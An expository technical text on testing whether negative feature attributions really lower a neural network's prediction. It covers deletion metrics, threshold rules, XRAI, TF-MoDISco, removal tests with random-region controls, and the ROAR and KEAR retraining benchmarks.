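Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, point out a flaw in the usual deletion test for time series. When an analyst deletes many points at once, positive and negative removal effects can cancel. For example, deleting one hospital measurement might lower a predicted probability from 0.8 to 0.5, and then deleting another might raise it back to 0.8. Deleting both together would leave the prediction unchanged, so a method that correctly picked out the two most influential points would appear to have failed.

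Jang and colleagues demonstrate the effect with a model that predicts deaths from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. When they masked the 10% of points with the largest absolute IG attributions, 97.4% of predictions stayed the same. When they instead masked the 10% with the most positive attributions, 85.5% stayed the same. They use this difference to criticise the test, but it is also indirect evidence that IG's signs carry information. If the signs had been random, the individual effects of masking positive points would not have added up so much better.

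Their replacement deletes points one at a time, in order of absolute attribution, and adds up the size of every change:

$$\text{CPD}(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \bigl\lVert F(x_k) - F(x_{k+1}) \bigr\rVert_1$$

$x_k$ is the input after $k$ deletions, $F$ gives the probabilities of all classes, and the double bars mean the sum of the absolute changes. In the hospital example, each deletion changes the predicted probability by 0.3, so the two changes no longer cancel. On MIMIC-III, IG scored 0.342 with absolute values and 0.248 with signed ones, and the best of three recent competing methods scored 0.204. This measure treats both kinds of point fairly, but it can't detect a wrong sign because it counts a rise and a fall the same.

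*TempShap* (2026) applies signed Shapley values to forecasts and accounts for inputs that can substitute for one another, like the two a's in "aacb". Accounting for them improved its rankings in tests that replace single values with the mean.

In *TimeSliver*, Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) introduce a classifier that gives every time point separate scores for positive influence, which pushes the prediction towards the predicted class, and negative influence, which pushes it away. They report that it is consistently among the best of the methods they compared at finding both. Part of this advantage may come from the classifier's design, which combines time segments linearly so that their contributions are easy to separate. An LSTM's gates don't allow contributions to be separated so simply, so these results don't show that the signs for an LSTM are equally reliable.

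## Can a threshold mark regions that push a prediction down?

A threshold on attributions can suggest which regions lower a prediction, but an analyst has to remove a region to find out whether it does. Anyone who points at a dark blue patch on a heatmap and says that it counts against the class is already applying a threshold by eye. An explicit threshold $t > 0$ makes this step repeatable. It defines the negative region as the set of features with attributions below $-t$:

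$$R = \{\, i : \phi_i < -t \,\}$$

If the region pushes the prediction down, its removal effect is negative, meaning that the output rises when baseline values replace all of the region's features at once.

### Choosing the threshold

Suppose that ten features have these attributions:

$$-0.40,\ -0.25,\ -0.12,\ -0.08,\ -0.03,\ -0.02,\ 0,\ +0.10,\ +0.30,\ +0.60$$

The size of the negative region depends on how the analyst sets $t$.

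| Rule | Example | Features marked |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | $t = 0.2$ | 2 |
| Quantile | The lowest 30% of attributions | 3 |
| Share of the negative total | The fewest features that hold 90% of it | 4 |
| Null distribution | $t = 0.3$, if only 1% of attributions for shuffled inputs lie below $-0.3$ | 1 |

A fixed threshold has the same units as the explained output, so $t = 0.2$ means something different for a probability than for a logit. A fixed threshold also requires attributions that are comparable between inputs. *Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (2022) explains a network that predicts whether people will think part of a phone screen is tappable. The paper warns that raw values from XRAI, a region-based method described below, can't be compared between examples. Values from DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks,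 may be comparable because their sum is tied to the predicted probability.

A quantile threshold adapts to the scale of each input but always marks the same share of features. If an input had ten features, all with positive attributions, the lowest 30% would still contain three of them, so the analyst also has to require a negative sign.

The third rule depends on the sum of all negative attributions, including those that are only noise. If we add 10,000 pixels with attributions of $-0.0001$ each, the negative total grows from $-0.90$ to $-1.90$. To reach 90% of the new total, the rule marks all six original negative features and 8,100 of the noise pixels.

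A null distribution shows what attributions look like when the input contains no meaningful pattern, but even a strict threshold can mark many features in a large input. A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, so a threshold that 1% of shuffled pixels pass would mark about 500 pixels in an image with no negative region. The shuffling also has to leave some structure in place, because a photograph with all its pixels shuffled is coloured noise, and attributions for noise may be a poor guide to attributions for photographs.

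### Superpixels, regions and DNA segments

Single pixels are rarely meaningful, so several methods work with groups of pixels. For images, LIME hides random sets of superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. A negative weight in its linear model means that showing the superpixel is associated with a lower output in this fit.

The choice of features can affect these signs. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, applied LIME to a decision tree that identifies the copyists of a medieval Bible. With the original ten features, LIME gave the right signs in the example they examined. They then overwrote three randomly chosen features with an extreme value. LIME's own measure of fit rose from 0.13 to 0.39, but some signs were wrong, so a better fit doesn't guarantee correct signs.

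XRAI groups pixels after computing their attributions. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) developed it because they found IG unreliable for single pixels. They constructed functions of two pixels whose output is 1 at the input and drops sharply if either pixel changes. Both pixels matter equally at that input, but IG gave one of them an attribution of zero for some of these functions, because IG also averages over the function's behaviour far from the input.

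The method cuts the image into overlapping segments, using six settings of a segmentation program so that the result doesn't depend on any one setting. It widens each segment by 5 pixels to include the edges of objects. It then computes IG with black and white baselines and repeatedly adds the segment with the highest attribution per pixel, until the chosen segments cover the image or none are left. The analyst can stop at an area threshold, such as the first 10% of the image.

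In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the IG attributions for the class "cat" had a positive sum inside the box around the cat and a negative sum inside the box around the dog. This fits how softmax works, since removing the dog lowers the probability of "dog" and leaves more for the other classes.

XRAI adds the most positive segments first, so negative regions come last. An analyst looking for negative regions could reverse the sign of every attribution before running XRAI. Adding up attributions can still hide a negative patch inside a larger positive segment. Kapishnikov and colleagues welcome this cancellation when it removes scattered strong values, but it also removes detail, according to the study of phone screens.

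A grey pixel's attribution can also have opposite signs under the black and white baselines. In a linear model where a mid-grey pixel has weight $w$, its attribution is $0.5w$ with the black baseline and $-0.5w$ with the white one. The average of these signed values is zero, however large $w$ is.

TF-MoDISco searches DNA for patterns where transcription factors, the proteins that control genes, may bind. *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)* (Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues, 2018) describes how the program selects short segments called seqlets. The program adds up the attributions in a window that slides along the sequence one letter at a time. It can do the same for shuffled sequences that keep the counts of neighbouring letter pairs, and use those totals as a null distribution. If the analyst doesn't supply shuffled sequences, the program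 fits a distribution to the real totals, assuming that small ones are mostly noise.

The program then estimates what share of the windows at each score come from the null distribution. Suppose that 1% of the shuffled windows and 9% of the real ones have total scores near $-2$. If both sets have equal weight, then $1/(1 + 9)$, or 10%, of the windows with that score come from shuffled sequences. The analyst chooses an acceptable share, and the program finds separate thresholds for positive and negative windows.

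By default, another rule can override these thresholds. If fewer than 3% or more than 20% of all windows pass, the program sets a new threshold on absolute values to bring the share within those limits. So even if no window stands out from the shuffled sequences, 3% of them still pass. Because the new threshold applies to both signs, it can exclude every negative window when the positive totals are much larger than the negative ones. An option keeps the positive and negative thresholds separate, but it is off by default.

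To form segments, the program takes the window with the largest absolute total, extends it on both sides, discards windows that overlap it by more than half, and repeats. It then labels each segment's contribution to each prediction task as positive, negative or neutral, and groups segments with the same labels. Segments that lower an output can therefore form their own group. Each group must contain at least 100 segments or 1% of the total, whichever is smaller, so it provides evidence from repetition across many sequences, which a single photograph can't.

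*A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024) applied a later version of the method to sequences labelled as positive and compared the patterns with known human ones. Such a comparison can show that a pattern is biologically plausible, but not whether removing it would raise or lower the network's output. Analysing only positive sequences may also miss patterns that prevent a positive prediction, which are probably more common in negative sequences.

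### A negative effect that the threshold misses

A threshold can miss features that lower the output together, because each may have only a small attribution. Take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \max(x_1, x_2)$$

at $(1, 1)$, with a baseline of $(0, 0)$. The output is 0 at the input and 1 at the baseline. Whichever feature comes first lowers the output by 1, and the other then changes nothing, so each has a Shapley value of $-0.5$. A threshold of $t = 0.6$ finds no negative region, although the two features together have a removal effect of $0 - 1 = -1$.

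Occlusion would miss them at any threshold, because removing either one alone leaves the output at 0.

The fixed threshold does worse with more features. For $f = 1 - \max(x_1, \dots, x_n)$ with every input at 1, each Shapley value is $-1/n$. With 100 pixels, each value is $-0.01$, but their joint removal effect is still $-1$. Doubling an image's width and height also divides each pixel into four, so a fixed threshold that marked the original pixel may mark none of the new ones.

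Adding up attributions over a group solves the problem here, as long as the group contains all of these features. But XRAI divides the sum by the region's area, so its attribution per pixel is still only $-1/n$. A fixed threshold on that average would miss the region, although XRAI could rank it as the most negative.

### A negative region that raises the output

A threshold can also mark a region that pushes the prediction down. For a model with three features, let $v$ be the output when only the listed features are present.

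| Features present | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1 | −6 |
| 2 | −6 |
| 1 and 2 | −6 |
| 3 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 |

Feature 1 lowers the output by 6 if it comes first. It makes no difference if it comes second, and raises the output by 1 if it comes last. Its Shapley value averages over the six possible orders:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}(-6) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0) + \tfrac{1}{3}(1) = -1.67$$

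Feature 2 has the same value by symmetry, and feature 3 gets $+4.33$, so the attributions sum to 1. With $t = 1$, the negative region consists of features 1 and 2, whose attributions sum to $-3.33$. But removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0, so their removal effect is $+1$.

The attributions are negative because features 1 and 2 sharply lower the output when feature 3 is absent. In the actual input, feature 3 is present and cancels that effect. A reader who used the attributions to judge what the region does in this input would therefore be wrong.

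Treating the region as one unit doesn't correct the sign. If features 1 and 2 always enter together, they change the output by $-6$ when they enter before feature 3 and by $+1$ when they enter after it, so the pair's Shapley value is the average, $-2.5$. A LIME-style linear fit to the four equally weighted on-off combinations of the pair and feature 3 gives the pair the same value.

### Testing a region by removing it

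The analyst should therefore treat a negative region as a hypothesis and measure its removal effect:

$$E(R) = f(x) - f(x_{R \leftarrow r})$$

Here $x_{R \leftarrow r}$ is the input with replacement values $r$ in the region. In the example with the maximum, removing both features would give $E = -1$. In the three-feature example, $E = +1$ would refute the claim.

A value below zero isn't enough, because removing almost any part of the input might raise the output. The analyst should repeat the test with random regions of the same size. If $N$ random regions include $k$ with a removal effect at least as negative as that of $R$, a simple measure of how unusual $R$ is would be

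$$p = \frac{k + 1}{N + 1}$$

If none of 99 random regions is as negative as $R$, this gives $p = 0.01$. An analyst who tests ten candidate regions should use a stricter limit, because if the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of ten ineffective regions has $p \leq 0.01$ is almost 10%.

Random regions should match the shape of $R$ as well as its size. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed 90% of each photograph in a bird dataset and trained networks on what was left. The networks reached 61.95% accuracy when the removed pixels were scattered at random, but only 5.33% when they formed a single random rectangle. A compact region compared with scattered pixels could therefore seem unusually important just because it is compact. A better control is to move the outline of $R$ to other parts of the image.

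The analyst also needs to vary the replacement, because it acts as the baseline. For example, a grey patch can lower the output compared with black but raise it compared with white. With text, the analyst has to choose between deleting words and zeroing their vectors, as with the LSTMs above.

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez propose averaging over many possible values instead of choosing a single baseline. They measure the expected error in the prediction when a feature's value is unknown, which captures the feature's importance but not the direction of its effect. Averaging the signed change would keep the direction, but the average can hide larger positive and negative effects, as it can with a background dataset.

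Tests on groups can also show that an explanation is useful even when its scores for single features are inaccurate. For one news excerpt, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez found that a classifier needed the 6 top-ranked words from IG, 13 from gradient times input and 17 from slopes. When they kept those words and replaced the others at random, the predicted class stayed the same in about 75% of cases for all three methods. IG's top-ranked words formed a small, sufficient group, although its scores matched the importance of single words poorly. The test used absolute values, so it provides no evidence about signs.

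### Inputs unlike the training data

Removing a region can produce an input unlike anything in the training data. The output may then change because the network never learned to handle such inputs, not because of what the region contained.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this problem can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on normal photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for classification remained. The original network had failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar.

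This can make a region look negative when it isn't. Suppose an odd-looking input makes a network with 1,000 classes give every class a probability of 0.001. A class that started at 0.9 loses 0.899, while one that started at 0.0001 gains 0.0009. For the second class, any region whose removal has this effect would seem to have been pushing the prediction down. For the first class, the same effect could hide a region that really was lowering the output.

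Random regions of the same shape are useful controls because removing them makes the input unfamiliar in much the same way. Replacing a region with a blurred patch or a patch from another photograph may also look less unusual than a black rectangle. If the removal effect keeps the same sign across several such replacements and differs clearly from the effect of removing the control regions, an unfamiliar input is a less likely explanation.

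### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues propose retraining to avoid unfamiliar inputs. Their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), ranks the pixels of every training and test image by attribution and replaces the highest-ranked share with the average colour. They then train networks from scratch on the altered images. If accuracy falls sharply, the removed pixels contained information that the remaining ones don't.

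Several popular methods did worse than random in this test. On Food 101, a set of photographs of dishes, networks reached 84.54% accuracy with full images. Removing 90% of the pixels at random lowered accuracy to 68.37%, while removing the 90% with the highest IG attributions lowered it only to 80.87%. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar result on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, where accuracy with IG did not drop until 70% of the pixels were gone.

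Cai and colleagues attribute part of this failure to what they call the Sign issue. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest attributions first, which leaves the strongly negative ones. As in the experiment described earlier, these pixels can lie on the object and still identify it. They may support another class more, or they may be weak positive contributors.

They describe two other orders of removal. KEAR, for "keep and retrain", removes the lowest attributions first and so keeps the most positive pixels. The order they write as |ROAR| removes the largest absolute values first, whatever their sign. With 90% of the pixels removed, the three tests leave different pixels:

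| Test | Pixels that stay | Expected accuracy for a good method |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | The 10% with the lowest attributions | Low |
| KEAR | The 10% with the highest attributions | High |
| \|ROAR\| | The 10% with attributions closest to zero | Low |

### Why negative pixels can become more informative

Cai and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that removal can make negative features more informative about the class than they were before. Let $I(S; y)$ be the mutual information between a set of features $S$ and the class $y$, which measures how much knowing $S$ reduces uncertainty about whether an input belongs to $y$. They call $S_1$ primary and $S_2$ secondary evidence for $y$ if

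$$I(S_1; y) > I(S_2; y) \gg 0 \quad \text{and} \quad I(S_2; y^*) > I(S_2; y)$$

where $y^*$ is another class that shares $S_2$. The theorem is

$$\tilde I(S_2; y) > I(S_2; y)$$

where the tilde marks the value after ROAR has removed the highest attributions.

In a hypothetical dataset with equal numbers of 0s, 1s and 7s, an upright stroke appears in every 1, a quarter of the 7s and none of the 0s. At first, 20% of the images with the stroke are 7s. If the stroke has a positive attribution for 1 and a negative one for 7, ROAR removes it from the 1s and leaves it in the 7s. Every image that still has the stroke is then a 7. The mutual information between the stroke and the class 7 rises from 0.043 to 0.143 bits, and a retrained network can use this to recognize 7s.

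However, the theorem fails in some cases that fit the definition. If the stroke appears in only 10% of the 7s, the mutual information falls from 0.125 to 0.055 bits. The stroke was useful mainly as evidence against a 7, and removing it from the 1s takes that use away. The proof doesn't account for this case because it uses a first-order approximation, which can fail when a large share of all inputs belong to the other class and contain the feature. With ten equally common classes and the stroke still in 10% of the 7s, the mutual information rises from almost zero to 0.034 bits, so the exception matters less when there are many classes.

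### Accuracy with 90% of the pixels removed

Cai and colleagues tested the slope, IG and SmoothGrad, which averages slopes over noisy copies of the input. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL10, another set of colour photographs. The table shows the accuracy of the retrained networks in per cent.

| Dataset and test | Random | Slope | SmoothGrad | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ROAR | 78.62 | 88.93 | 89.30 | 97.02 |
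| MNIST, KEAR | 78.62 | 94.38 | 97.34 | 98.99 |
| CIFAR-10, ROAR | 63.34 | 74.05 | 84.16 | 79.54 |
| CIFAR-10, KEAR | 63.34 | 72.58 | 83.45 | 83.86 |
| STL10, ROAR | 60.19 | 62.16 | 65.85 | 60.66 |
| STL10, KEAR | 60.19 | 60.42 | 62.71 | 71.99 |

On MNIST, the 10% of pixels with the lowest IG attributions were enough to reach 97.02% accuracy, close to the original network's 99.04%. A blue region on a digit may therefore be part of what identifies the digit, rather than background.

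However, the surviving pixels may not fully explain the result. The attributions explain a particular class, so the class also affects which pixels survive. A new network could learn to recognise the class partly from the pattern of removed pixels. These results alone don't show how much the network learned from that pattern and how much from the surviving pixels.

The published tables don't include accuracies for |ROAR| with full retraining. They cover |RAFT-C|, which removes pixels in the same order but takes less compute because it retrains only the last layer, using 10% of the training images. On MNIST, accuracy fell to 11.35% with IG, against 32.87% with random removal. Exactly 11.35% of the MNIST test images are 1s, so the network probably predicted 1 for every image. On ImageNet with ResNet50, accuracy was 6.92% with IG and 12.98% with random removal, matching the 6% gap mentioned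 earlier. On CIFAR-10, IG did no better than random removal, at 19.65% against 19.12%.

These results broadly support the Sign issue, as does an earlier finding by Hooker and colleagues. The slope, IG and Guided Backpropagation all went from worse than random to slightly better than random when they squared the attributions, which ranks pixels by absolute value. They concluded that negative values may matter as much as positive ones.

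Hooker and colleagues also tried keeping the most positive pixels and found that this barely distinguished one method from another. Cai and colleagues reply that the earlier comparison mixed signed attributions with squared ones, which made ROAR seem better at distinguishing methods. In their own tests, which used only signed attributions, KEAR ranked IG first on all three datasets.

Retraining has other weaknesses. If two features contain the same information, removing one may not reduce accuracy, even if the original network relied on it. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez therefore argue that ROAR measures what the data contain, not how the original network makes predictions. Song and colleagues found that blurring a heatmap improved its average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, although blurring can't add information about the network. The scores probably improved because ROAR removes connected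 areas when the heatmap is blurry, instead of scattered pixels.

ROAR and KEAR together give a rough check on signs. Cai and colleagues suggest that pixels with positive attributions should be more useful for recognising the class than those with negative ones, so accuracy should be higher under KEAR than under ROAR. IG passes this check on all three datasets. The slope and SmoothGrad pass only on MNIST, although the differences on CIFAR-10 are small. Those failures are unsurprising, since the sign of a slope describes the effect of a small change in a pixel, not the effect of its presence. The check compares averages over a whole dataset and uses new networks, so an analyst who wants to know whether one region lowers one prediction still has to remove that region and run the original network.
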